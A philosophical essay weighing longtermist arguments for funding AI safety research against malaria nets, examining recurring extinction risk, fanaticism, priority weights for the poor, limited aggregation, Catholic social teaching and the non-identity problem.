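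With 10^14 future people, the research would equal the nets even if the money lowered the risk by only one in 500 million. Greaves and MacAskill describe what a skeptic would have to believe for the nets to win clearly: that there will be 10^14 future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001 percent of that chance. The money would then save 10,000 lives. They consider this combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious.

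Their figures for other dangers show how much their argument depends on AI risk. With 10^14 future people, they estimate that $100 spent on detecting asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, and $100 spent on health systems to prevent a pandemic saves 0.02. Both are less than the 0.025 lives they attribute to $100 of nets, while $100 spent on AI safety saves 100. So on their most cautious estimate of the future population, the argument succeeds only for AI, the danger whose estimates have the least evidence.

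### Risks that return every century

All these calculations assume that if humanity avoids a catastrophe now, it will survive for the long future in the estimate. But another catastrophe could end humanity a century later. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists have often handled this possibility badly, and that correcting the calculations makes their figures much smaller.

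He begins by distinguishing the risk in one century from the total risk over all of them. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years. If that cut applies to the total risk, humanity must have at least a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, which requires the risk to stay below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. People would therefore have to make the world about 100,000 times safer and keep it that way for ten million centuries, and nobody alive today can bind the later generations who would have to keep the risk that low.

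If the billion-dollar example instead assumes a constant 20 percent risk of extinction every century, humanity will last five centuries on average. With ten billion lives per century, preventing extinction now saves about 50 billion lives rather than 100 trillion. In general, the number of lives at stake is ten billion divided by the risk per century. The table keeps everything else the same, including the one-in-100,000 reduction in risk this century.

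| Risk per century | Approximate risk per year | Future lives at stake | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Multiple of nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | None | 100 trillion | 1 billion | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 10 trillion | 100 million | 500 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 trillion | 10 million | 50 |
| 20% | 0.22% | 50 billion | 500,000 | 2.5 |

Thorstad gives 40 billion rather than 50 billion lives in the 20 percent case because his average includes the chance that humanity doesn't survive this century. Either way, most of the advantage disappears. Almost no dispute about the price of nets or the effectiveness of AI research would reverse a ratio of 5,000, but a threefold error in either estimate could reverse a ratio of 2.5, and so could giving even moderate extra weight to the poor.

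The larger population estimate is harder to defend because it assumes that humanity settles the galaxy, which would take a very long time. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the chance that humanity lasts even 10,000 years is about one in five billion.

Thorstad points out that the great danger longtermists often cite to persuade people can weaken their case. If the danger remains great in every later century, there is less future to save and so less reason to save it. This effect is limited because a larger danger may also be easier to reduce. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10 percent, and the funder's money still prevents one such catastrophe in a hundred. The risk then falls by 0.1 percentage points, and even with a background risk of 20 percent per century, the research does 250 times as much good as the nets. This result depends largely on whether a billion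 dollars could prevent that large a share of catastrophes, which is harder to believe now that funders are spending so much more on the problem.

Thorstad argues that a second mistake is to consider one danger as though the others did not exist. He reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion to protect against engineered and natural plagues. In one of their models, the spending cost $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20 percent risk of extinction per century from all causes and assumes that the spending makes only the present century safer. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs. If the total risk is 1 percent per century, the cost is still at least $1,800.

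His third complaint is that longtermists tend to ask how many people a planet could support, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. In much of the world, women already have fewer than the two or so children needed to keep the population steady. Thorstad reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the average settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, the funder's research would save 200,000 to 300,000 lives in expectation, at most 1.5 times as many as the nets, even if humanity faced no other risk of extinction. Assuming a constant birth rate for many centuries is somewhat suspect, as is assuming ten billion lives per century for a million years.

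Longtermists can appeal to what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils hypothesis, that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will soon be permanently safe. If that is true, the long future is again at stake. Thorstad doubts it, and notes that MacAskill has also given reasons for doubt. But a funder need not be confident in the hypothesis. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent per century, and gives a 1 percent chance that it will fall almost to zero after this century and stay there for a million years. The average number of lives at stake is then about a trillion, and the research is again about 50 times better than nets. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against people who present the largest numbers as cautious estimates. It doesn't establish that the argument fails, because even a modest doubt about constant risk restores much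 of the research's advantage.

### Can anyone aim at the far future?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney raises a related doubt about whether people can predict what their actions will do. He separates two objections. The first is that nothing anyone does now may be able to improve the far future, and the second is that some actions might improve it, but nobody can tell them apart from actions that would make it worse or make no difference. He mainly pursues the second. Forecasts of politics, economics and technology become less accurate over longer periods, and it is hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries later.

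Greaves and MacAskill concede that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might well have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably have missed the value of speeding up science. But they think such ignorance calls for more modest estimates rather than for giving up. AI safety work would have no expected benefit only if it were as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer, and they find that too pessimistic.

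Some changes are easier to predict than others because they tend to last. Tarsney considers attempts to put the world in one lasting state rather than another. Extinction is the clearest example of such a state, since an extinct species stays extinct. Survival has to be stable as well, or saving humanity now accomplishes little. The funder's effect can also end for other reasons. If engineers would have made AI safe in 2040 without her help, for example, her money changes things only until then. Tarsney represents all such events with a yearly probability that something cancels her effect.

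In one version of Tarsney's model, as Thorstad describes it, a donor has $1 million. She can spend it on health and add 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, or use it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending on survival is the better choice as long as the yearly risk afterwards is below 0.0135 percent, or about 1.3 percent per century. Thorstad then supposes settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on. The risk now has to be below about 0.15 percent per century, and at Tarsney's original threshold the health spending does 500 times as much good.

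Tarsney argues that because nobody knows the yearly risk, a careful donor has to average over many possible values, including very low ones. When he does this, the longtermist option looks robust in terms of expected value. But on some reasonable views about the facts, nearly all of that value comes from minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On those views, the argument works only for someone willing to base her decisions on such small probabilities.

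### When tiny probabilities decide

Philosophers call this willingness fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble's expected value is 1,000 times higher. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die and save no one, and most people would think it at least permissible to save the 1,000.

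The main defense is that every alternative seems worse. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a long series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller chance of success than the one before but a far larger prize. Someone who accepts every exchange ends up trading a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Someone who refuses at some point has to hold that no prize, however large, could make up for a drop in probability from, say, 40 percent to 39.99 percent. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that it leads to other strange conclusions, including extreme aversion to risk.

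Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities in their case are not so small. A cyclist runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying every 35 miles, and nobody thinks she is fanatical for wearing a helmet. The funder's chance of averting a catastrophe is ten times larger than that risk. They admit that the argument is weaker for someone with only $10,000 to give. Her donation would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and people rarely act on odds that small.

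The reply works much better for the smaller population estimate. A funder could arrive at an estimate of 10^24 future people by assigning a one-in-a-trillion chance to humanity filling the Milky Way. But her grant can produce that outcome only if it also prevents a catastrophe, so the chance that it leads to a settled galaxy is about one in a hundred quadrillion. A cyclist's reasons for wearing a helmet don't apply to odds that small. By contrast, the funder who assigned a 1 percent chance to a long, safe future on Earth has one chance in ten million of securing it, which is a small chance but not an absurd one. A longtermist who wants to avoid the charge of fanaticism should therefore give up the ratio of 50 trillion. She would lose little, since a much smaller ratio would still favor the research.

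The result is still hard to accept. If the funder chooses the research, the 200,000 people whom the nets would have saved will die, and there is a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that the research will prevent no catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and they only tentatively conclude that it doesn't fail for this reason. Beckstead's dissertation had already treated the problem as a paradox without a solution. He recommended that people keep using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully".

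Pettigrew attacks the use of expected value more directly. He imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second trip's expected value is higher by one species. Pettigrew thinks it can still be rational to take the safe trip, because rational choice depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as her probabilities and values. He also thinks that a moral decision should reflect the risk attitudes of the people it affects, with more weight given to the risk-averse.

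Money that longtermists spend to make a long and happy future more likely may also make a long and miserable one somewhat more likely, such as one in which a small elite enslaves everyone else. Pettigrew argues that if the worst outcomes count for more, it could be wrong to prevent extinction and right to hasten it. He expects most readers to find this troubling and examines ways to resist it. Greaves and MacAskill believe that risk aversion strengthens their case, because they are trying to prevent catastrophes. The disagreement depends on whether extinction is the worst thing that could happen, and Pettigrew's example suggests that it isn't. Research that makes a permanent tyranny less likely would be easier to defend against his objection than research that only prevents extinction.

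### Lives in rich and poor countries

So far, a death from malaria has counted the same whoever dies. In his dissertation, Beckstead also compares lives by their effects on later generations. His reasoning depends on what he called ripple effects. Curing a child's blindness helps the child, and it also frees her parents' time and may make her a more productive adult. These benefits spread from person to person, and over a long enough period they may be more valuable than the cure. Beckstead noted that economists assume something similar when they expect today's investments to keep compounding.

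He then applied this to saving lives. He argued that people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive, so saving one of their lives probably has larger ripple effects. Other things being equal, it could therefore be substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary paraphrases the passage, attributing it only to "a well-placed young longtermist", and treats it as evidence of a racist strain in longtermist thinking. The people it ranks lower are often poor because of long histories of injustice, and the ranking uses the results of that injustice as a reason to help them less.

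Defenders stress the words "other things being equal", because saving a life in a rich country costs far more. If it costs a hundred times as much, a donor should prefer it only if its ripple effects are more than a hundred times as valuable, and Beckstead did not say they were. He had also excluded questions of justice from the dissertation. On this reading, he was following an assumption to its conclusion, as philosophy students often do, and was not advising anyone to stop buying nets. Others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, accept the caveat but still think people should be very reluctant to make arguments that could move resources from the worst off to the best off.

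The caveat is a better reply to the practical charge than to the moral one. If a company could send one free shipment of medicine to either Switzerland or Congo, at the same cost and saving the same number of lives, Beckstead's reasoning would favor Switzerland. The option for the poor would favor Congo, for nearly the opposite reason, because the Congolese patients would be less able to get the medicine any other way. The ranking is also open to doubt on its own terms. Someone applying the same method in 1200 might have ranked the engineers and scholars of the Islamic world far above the people of England, with no idea that the Industrial Revolution would begin in England.

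A longtermist can reject the ranking without giving up the argument from future numbers. Extinction would end the future regardless of who was rich at the time, so the billion-dollar example doesn't require valuing a Swiss life above a Congolese one. But the passage shows what can happen when a person's importance depends partly on what she will contribute to later generations.

### Attention and injustice

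Crary also makes a broader charge, which is her main one. She argues that longtermism draws attention away from present misery and leaves unexamined the economic and political structures that cause it. In her view, people who compare everything with the loss of trillions of future lives come to see the deaths of millions as minor. Her example is climate change, which is already killing and displacing people. Longtermists give it less priority than AI or engineered viruses because they think it probably won't wipe out humanity. She also fears that the numbers could justify almost any means, including steps that cause millions of deaths in the near term.

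Longtermists have a fairly good answer to the last point. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument does not justify atrocities, because the moral bans on them are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar good. They suggest that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Their argument is also narrower than Crary's description implies. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and choices. Someone could accept it and still think that most public money should go to schools, hospitals and pensions.

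The evidence on attention is less clear. Coefficient Giving plans to spend heavily on AI, but its enlarged 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations is nearly double what it gave to them over the whole previous decade. It described the increase as a one-off surge, however, and a funder that deliberately divides its money among causes is not following the argument from future numbers to its conclusion. Its grants show that a funder can care about AI risk and still give generously to the poor, but not what a funder would do if she believed that the research was 5,000 times better.

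Crary's deeper objection is to method, and it would apply to many supporters of bed nets too. She argues that effective altruists compare single interventions by how much well-being they produce, judged from an impartial standpoint. They can record that a Congolese child is likely to die of malaria, but not that her country is poor partly because of what other people did to it. Some effective altruists reply that they can evaluate social movements and political reform as well. Beckstead, for example, counted better political systems among the changes that might improve the far future. Crary answers that no such evaluation can succeed without the history that the impartial standpoint leaves out.

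She overstates the difficulty, since an analyst can study the history of Congo and still count lives impartially. But the history could matter in a way that counting lives does not capture. Thorstad mentions that duties to repair past wrongs might take precedence over duties to benefit the far future. If the funder's fortune came partly from wrongs done to the people who now need nets, the funder would owe them some of the money. A debtor has to pay even when somebody else would get more good from the money.

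## How much extra weight would the poor need?

In the billion-dollar example, AI safety research does 5,000 times as much good as malaria nets if 100 trillion people are still to come, and 5 × 10^13 times as much on the larger estimate, which includes people who settle space. Both ratios depend on valuing every life equally, and someone who believes that the poor come first can object to that. Her mildest alternative is weighted priority.

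### Weights that rise with poverty

Suppose the weight of a benefit is inversely proportional to the recipient's income raised to some power n. If future people are 20 times richer than today's extremely poor, a benefit to an extremely poor child counts 20^n times as much as the same benefit to a future person. At n = 0 everyone counts equally, and higher values give the poor more priority. The table shows the two ratios divided by these weights. Nets do more good when the result is below one.

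| n | Weight of a benefit to an extremely poor person | Research's advantage with 10^14 future people | Research's advantage with 10^24 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 1 | 20 | 250 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| 2 | 400 | 12.5 | 1.25 × 10^11 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.6 | 6 × 10^9 |
| 10.5 | 4.6 × 10^13 | 10^-10 | 1.1 |

Economists use the same formula to compare the value of an extra dollar to people with different incomes. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government set n at 1, the British Treasury uses 1.3 to compare gains to rich and poor households, and William Nordhaus used 2 in a climate model he published in 2008. With values in this range, the research keeps an advantage of 12.5 to 250 on the smaller population estimate. Greaves and MacAskill predicted roughly this result in a 2019 draft of their paper. They thought only "quite an extreme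 priority weighting" would favor the present poor, but didn't say how extreme.

The result changes if Thorstad is right about recurring risks. With a 1 percent risk of extinction in every century, the research is only 50 times better than nets, and the Treasury's n of 1.3 makes the two almost equal. With a 20 percent risk, the ratio is 2.5, and an n of about 0.3 is enough to make them equal. Whether priority for the poor would change a funder's decision therefore depends more on how long humanity is likely to last than on the exact value of n.

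It is also doubtful that an economist's n should apply to lives. Economists give a poor family's dollar more weight mainly because it buys food or medicine, while a rich family would hardly miss what its dollar buys. That reason does not apply to lives. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, and 20 times that is about $22,000 a year, a modest income in a rich country. With n = 3, the funder would have to save one extremely poor child rather than 7,999 people who earn $22,000 a year. Few Catholics would accept this, since their tradition holds that God can give the poor special care without thinking them worth more than other people. So most supporters of the option for the poor would reject the implications of the n that outweighs the smaller ratio.

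The calculation also simplifies a lot. It measures how well off people are by income alone, treats every child who gets a net as extremely poor, and ignores the 80,000 people now alive whom the research saves in expectation. Most importantly, it gives all future people the same income. A prioritarian weights each person separately, so she can't use the average. If one in 5,000 future people is as poor as the poorest are today, the billion lives that the research saves in expectation include 200,000 extremely poor ones. The nets save the same number of extremely poor people, and both groups get the same weight, so no value of n can favor the nets.

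A one-in-5,000 chance that everyone in the future is that poor would have the same effect. Greaves and MacAskill consider such futures a serious possibility, and say that climate change, a repressive world government or AI with the wrong goals could cause them. Some longtermist projects aim to prevent these futures. A person who would otherwise live under a permanent tyranny is about as badly off as anyone could be, so extra weight for the worst off strengthens the case for helping her.

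### When the number of people varies

Preventing extinction is harder for a prioritarian to assess than preventing a tyranny, because it changes how many people there will be. Prioritarians give more weight to people who would be worse off without help. A child at risk of malaria would have a short life without a net. But without research to prevent extinction, someone who would have been born in 2300 might never exist, and it isn't clear that a person who never exists is badly off.

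One solution is to value her whole life, starting from the level at which a life is barely worth living. Suppose that level is 1, a full life in extreme poverty reaches 2, and a typical future life reaches 40. The prioritarian gives each small gain in well-being less weight the higher up the scale it comes. With n = 2, the weighted gains from level 1 upward add up to 0.5 for the poor life and 0.975 for the future life. So the future life counts for almost twice as much as the poor one, whereas in the table it counted for one 400th as much. A higher n brings the two values closer together, but it can never make the future life count for less, because that life includes every gain in the poor life and more.

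A defender of the poor can answer that the child isn't starting from level 1. If she dies at two, she will have had hardly any life, so saving her deserves far more weight. This is a fair reply, but it depends heavily on the level assigned to a very short life. Under the formula, the weight grows without limit as that level approaches zero, so a low enough level can reverse almost any ratio, and nobody has a principled way to choose the level.

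Greaves and MacAskill maintain that their argument survives, and may become stronger, if ex post prioritarianism replaces utilitarianism. On the ex post view, the decision-maker first weights how people's lives turn out in each possible outcome, then averages over the outcomes. A footnote in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) describes an ex ante version, which gives priority to people whose lives are likely to go worst. This version is more favorable to a child who faces near-certain death, but it requires assigning an expected level of well-being to everyone, including people who will probably never be born.

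The total view in population ethics raises another difficulty. It implies that a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. *Population Ethics*, a chapter in an online introduction to utilitarianism, notes that many people find this counterintuitive, but adds that the total view need not favor maximizing the population in practice.

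Prioritarianism makes the problem worse. On the total view, 100 lives at well-being level 1 equal one life at level 100. If the prioritarian instead adds up the square roots of people's well-being (an n of 0.5), only ten lives at level 1 are needed. A formula meant to favor the poor can then rank a world higher when it has many more poor people in it, which nobody who shaped the option for the poor wanted.

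A funder might not avoid arguments from astronomical numbers by switching to an egalitarian theory, which objects to the gap between people as well as the low position of the worst off. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas explain that additive theories, which value a world by summing the separate contributions of its people, support such arguments, while other theories need not. But they show that various egalitarian theories come to agree with prioritarianism, which is additive, when enough people exist whom a decision doesn't affect. They also argue that the real world may contain enough such people.

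### Absolute priority and two repairs

Lexical priority makes these calculations unnecessary, because the number of better-off future people makes no difference, whether it is 10^14 or 10^24. Some Catholic writers, such as the theologian and economist Albino Barrera, already rank moral claims.

Lexical priority blocks far more than longtermism. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and hardly anyone there is extremely poor. The Dutch government would have to stop maintaining its dikes and spend the money on malaria and hunger until nobody in the world was poor. It would also have to close schools for children who aren't poor and stop paying pensions to anyone above the poverty line. The last people in poverty are often the hardest to reach, perhaps because they live in a war zone, so these services might not resume for a very long time.

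A supporter could reply that a flood would make many Dutch people poor, so the dikes protect people who would otherwise have a claim. That seems right, but the same reasoning also supports the AI research, because an AI catastrophe would kill poor people along with everyone else, and a permanent tyranny could impoverish billions. Lexical priority was also supposed to protect the poor from fanaticism about the future, but it leads to fanaticism about tiny probabilities of helping them. If any benefit to the poor outranks every benefit to others, a one-in-a-trillion chance of lifting one family out of poverty outranks a hospital that would certainly save a thousand middle-class patients.

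One repair is to give priority to basic needs instead of to poor people. Everyone's food, safe water, shelter and protection from deadly disease would come first, and other claims would wait. This is close to the American bishops' rule that needs come before luxuries. It would allow the dikes, because protection from drowning is a basic need. But it would still make universities and generous pensions wait, and it doesn't settle the choice between nets and AI research, because survival is at stake in both. If only people now alive count, nets come first on the cautious estimate of risk, but if future people's basic needs count too, the research comes first again.

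A more flexible version would give needs below the threshold a very large but finite weight. Universities could then stay open, but a large enough future population could outweigh the poor. The threshold therefore either forbids too much or fails to guarantee priority to the poor.

The second repair is to reserve a share of resources for the poor and allocate the rest on other grounds. The funder could spend half her billion dollars on nets, which would save 100,000 people, and the other half on research. However much more good the research is expected to do than the nets, she gives up at most half of its expected benefit, and probably less, because the first dollars usually do the most good. The poor's share stays the same however many future people there might be, and money is still left for other causes.

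The reserved share has an old precedent in Leviticus, which requires farmers to leave the edges of their fields unharvested for the poor and the foreigner. The text doesn't specify how wide the edges should be, and rabbis later set a minimum of one sixtieth of the crop in the Mishnah. A modern funder would face the same problem, because the option for the poor gives no reason to reserve 50 percent rather than 5. She would also need to decide whether the share applies to each donor or to society as a whole. If it applies to society, she could point to other donors' spending on malaria and put her entire billion into research. Still, the reserved share is the more workable of the two repairs, and a foundation that divides its budget among causes already does something like it.

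### Many small claims against a grave one

Another way to limit the influence of large numbers is to restrict which benefits we may add together. Kowalczyk (2024) explains in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* that many ethicists would save one person's life rather than any number of people's fingers, but would let that person die to save enough people from losing an arm. On this view, called limited or partial aggregation, lesser harms can together outweigh a graver one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness.

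Francis describes the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's version as the most popular. The greater the harm a person would suffer, the stronger her claim to help. The decision-maker discards any claim that is much weaker than the strongest claim on the other side, then adds up the remaining claims and helps the side with the larger total. Defenders argue that this respects people as separate individuals, because no single person suffers the combined pain of a million people's headaches.

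Limited aggregation gives a clear answer when the benefits to future people are small. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) describes a case in which Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. On a limited-aggregation view, she should save the life, however long the foundation would last.

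The billion-dollar example is different because a future person who never gets to live loses as much as a child who dies of malaria, if she loses anything. Her claim would then be as serious as the child's, and limited aggregation would allow the funder to add it to similar claims. If a defender of the poor relies only on the seriousness of the harm, the claims of future people will outweigh those of the poor by the same 5,000 to one.

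She does better if she also considers probability. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. Each citizen has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, it saves 50 lives, five times as many as the operation. But it raises each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million, while each patient gains nearly a whole life from the operation.

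Curran tests whether such small claims are relevant by asking what people may refuse to do for one another. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a tiny risk that a car will hit him if he crosses to help. Most people think he must cross. Curran argues that if a person may not protect himself from a tiny risk when a child's life is at stake, his claim against that risk can't compete with hers. Adding up 100 million such claims to outweigh a life would be like adding up headaches to outweigh one. The claims are weak because the money reduces the risk so little, whether the danger itself is large or small.

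Arthur could try to avoid this by thinking about outcomes instead of each person's prospects. If the 100 million risks were independent, like the risk of a car crash, he could expect to save about 50 people and could tell the ten patients so. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or no one. There is a 99.99995 percent chance that the research will save nobody, so Curran thinks he can't give the patients that justification. She concludes that on either approach, someone who limits aggregation should choose the operation.

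The deaths that nets prevent are mostly independent, so a funder who buys them can be almost certain that many children will live. That gives her the justification to others that Arthur lacked. But any one net is unlikely to prevent a death. Greaves and MacAskill point out in their 2019 draft that a view focused on each person's prospects would therefore also count against nets, and would favor programs such as cash transfers to people chosen in advance. A funder who used Curran's argument to defend malaria prevention would have to rely on outcomes rather than prospects, and the philosopher Bastian Steuwer argues that this form of limited aggregation faces a dilemma nobody has resolved.

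Francis accepts limited aggregation but rejects Curran's conclusion. In his example, 100 Texans face certain death, and eight million New Yorkers have a one-in-10,000 chance of all being killed. He thinks we should protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 people in expectation. To show the problem with ignoring small individual risks, he imagines a lottery that will kill a trillion people, chosen at random from a quintillion. Each person's risk is only one in a million, so a view based on each person's prospects could imply that we should save one man's left hand instead. Francis treats this as a decisive objection.

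He also argues that judging by outcomes fails to treat people as separate. Suppose a lottery with 100 million tickets will kill whoever holds the winning one. If Bill alone has a ticket, it is fine to ignore his risk and protect 99 million other people from broken fingers. If 99 million people have tickets, someone will almost certainly die, and a view focused on outcomes forbids protecting the fingers instead. Yet Bill's risk is the same in both cases, and every other ticket holder's risk is the same as his. Francis concludes that a small risk of death is relevant when weighed against a certain death, and that enough small risks can outweigh it. If so, the future people's claims add up.

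Curran anticipates part of this reply. If we treat a risk of death as being as grave as death and discount it only afterwards, a tiny chance that a plane will fall on an island's one inhabitant could rule out a flight path that saves millions of passengers time. Francis also thinks ordinary small risks are acceptable, such as the risk to pedestrians from driving someone with a broken finger to the hospital. So Francis's view needs to let small risks of death be weighed against certain deaths without letting them rule out every convenience.

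I find Curran's hesitation at the end telling.

She still believes that a plausible moral theory should at least permit people to work on catastrophic risks, but suspects that no theory can consistently permit this while refusing to add up small claims against a grave one. Her argument would also rule out much ordinary preparation for natural disasters, including those that mostly kill the poor. Heikkinen argues that someone who limits aggregation can deny that tiny claims ever create the high stakes on which Greaves and MacAskill base a duty to help the far future, and advises longtermists to argue against limited aggregation instead of trying to accommodate it.

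### Refusing to add

Catholic social teaching also makes a more basic objection, that the total is the wrong thing to measure. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a recent document of that teaching, says in paragraphs 60 and 61 that the common good is not a sum of individual goods. The idea is much older. The Second Vatican Council defined the common good as the social conditions that allow groups and individuals to reach their fulfillment more fully and easily. Honest courts, for example, benefit everyone in a town, but they can't be divided into individual shares.

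This means the funder can't justify her choice by telling a family in Congo that their child's death is acceptable because the total is higher without the net. But rejecting that justification doesn't settle how she should spend the money.

She could refuse to add people's claims together, a position that *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* explores. She would then compare individuals one at a time and help whoever has the strongest claim. This rule is harsh, because if every child at risk of malaria has an equally strong claim, saving 200,000 of them is no more urgent than saving one. The philosopher John Taurek accepted something like this, and suggested tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. This view fits badly with John Paul II's alarm at how many people were poor.

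Nets and research may also be too different to rank. A forum post, *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity to global poverty and existential risk. Two options are on a par if neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, so a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. If nets and research are on a par, saving another thousand children wouldn't make the nets the better choice. But then the funder may choose either, which is less than the strict reading requires.

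The common good could support either the research or the nets. Human survival is a condition of every other good and everyone shares in it, which is a reason to fund the research that doesn't depend on counting future people. Freedom from malaria is also a shared good, and most people in rich countries already have it. The option for the poor could settle the choice by requiring a society to extend to the poorest the protections that everyone else enjoys before it protects itself against new dangers. That rule would favor the nets without any adding up. Applied strictly, though, it would delay every defense against a new danger until the poorest had caught up, including raising Dutch dikes against a rising sea.

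## Can people who may never exist count among the poor?

In the billion-dollar example, almost everyone AI safety research helps has yet to be born. Longtermists add these people together, but some differences among them matter to the option for the poor. Suppose a girl will grow up in poverty in Kinshasa in the 2060s, whatever a foundation in San Francisco does this year. Suppose also that a comfortable man will live in 2300 only if humanity avoids extinction, and that a woman will live in 2300 under a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, with no say over her own life. The girl and the woman will each lack something they need, but if humanity dies out, the man will never exist to lack anything.

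### The poor of the next generations

The girl in Kinshasa is the easiest to include. In *Our Common Home belongs to all Generations*, the moral theologian Emmanuel Agius (2021) describes how Catholic social teaching widened its concern from workers impoverished by the industrial revolution to poor countries in the 1960s and 1970s and, since the early 1980s, to future generations. Agius holds that the option for the poor now covers these generations because they are voiceless and "downstream" in time, so they must live with decisions they had no part in. He compares their claim to that of old or disabled people, whom a community must support whether or not they contribute to its wealth. In his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis also asked Catholics to keep "the poor of the future in mind".

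There is fairly little theory behind this. In *Catholic Social Thought and Future Generations*, Wolfe (2008) reports the theologian William George's complaint that social teaching mentions future generations but never discusses them systematically. George proposed to fill the gap with Aquinas's account of the virtues. He argued that charity "extends to future neighbors" and that foresight is part of prudence.

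A secular philosopher would reach the same conclusion about the girl. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child did not exist when he left the glass, but he has still harmed her. By the same reasoning, the girl's poverty will be as real as anyone's is now. Her needs can compete with those of a child who needs a net today, but both are poor, so putting the poor first doesn't settle the conflict.

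### The non-identity problem

The broken glass is a simple case because the child would have existed anyway. Parfit pointed out that this is often untrue. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if someone's parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Even a bed net can change who is born, because parents whose baby it saves may wait longer before conceiving again. Larger changes eventually affect who everybody is. Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thought it plausible that one or two centuries after a community chose between two economic policies, nobody living there would have been born if it had chosen the other.

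Suppose a community uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, although still worth living. The people born in the worse period cannot say that the decision left them worse off, even though they seem to be its victims, because other people would have been born instead if the community had conserved its resources. This is the non-identity problem. Parfit also gives a smaller example, in which a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives him a bad start in life. Most people think she should have waited, but waiting would not have given him a better start, because she would have had a different child.

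Applied to poverty, the argument would excuse almost anything. A government could ruin a province for centuries and tell the people born there afterward that they would not otherwise have existed. Parfit did not accept this and suggested comparing the outcomes. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. With this principle, we can object to wasting the resources without having to identify a victim. But it applies only when the number of people stays the same, so we can't use it to decide whether anything is lost when nobody is born.

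Agius dismisses the non-identity problem in half a sentence, saying that no one may ignore the dignity of future generations "under the excuse of their 'non-identity'". This doesn't answer Parfit, but Agius also cites God's promise to Abraham and his descendants, which suggests an answer. A grandfather can set up a trust for his future grandchildren, whoever they turn out to be, and a trustee who steals the money wrongs the grandchildren who are eventually born. Christians could think of the future poor in the same way. Howard-Snyder (2017), in *An Ethics of Love and Future Generations*, asks whether the command to love one's neighbor can solve the problem. The command can at least give people a reason not to leave misery to whoever comes next, but this reason assumes that someone will come next.

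### Is never existing a loss?

Totalists, who think the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, count every life that could exist. For them, losing the comfortable man of 2300 is as bad as losing an equally good life in any other way. MacAskill assumes something similar in *What We Owe the Future*; as Clover (2022) explains in a review, he thinks it is morally valuable for future people to live, so long as they are happy enough.

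On person-affecting views, people who may never exist do not count among the poor, because what is bad must be bad for someone and nobody is wronged by never existing. A couple who stop at two children have not mistreated a third. In its simplest form, however, the view also implies that using up resources is not wrong if doing so changes who will exist. It is worse for no one, since the people who face the shortage would otherwise never have been born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many philosophers thought the obvious solution was to give up the person-affecting view.

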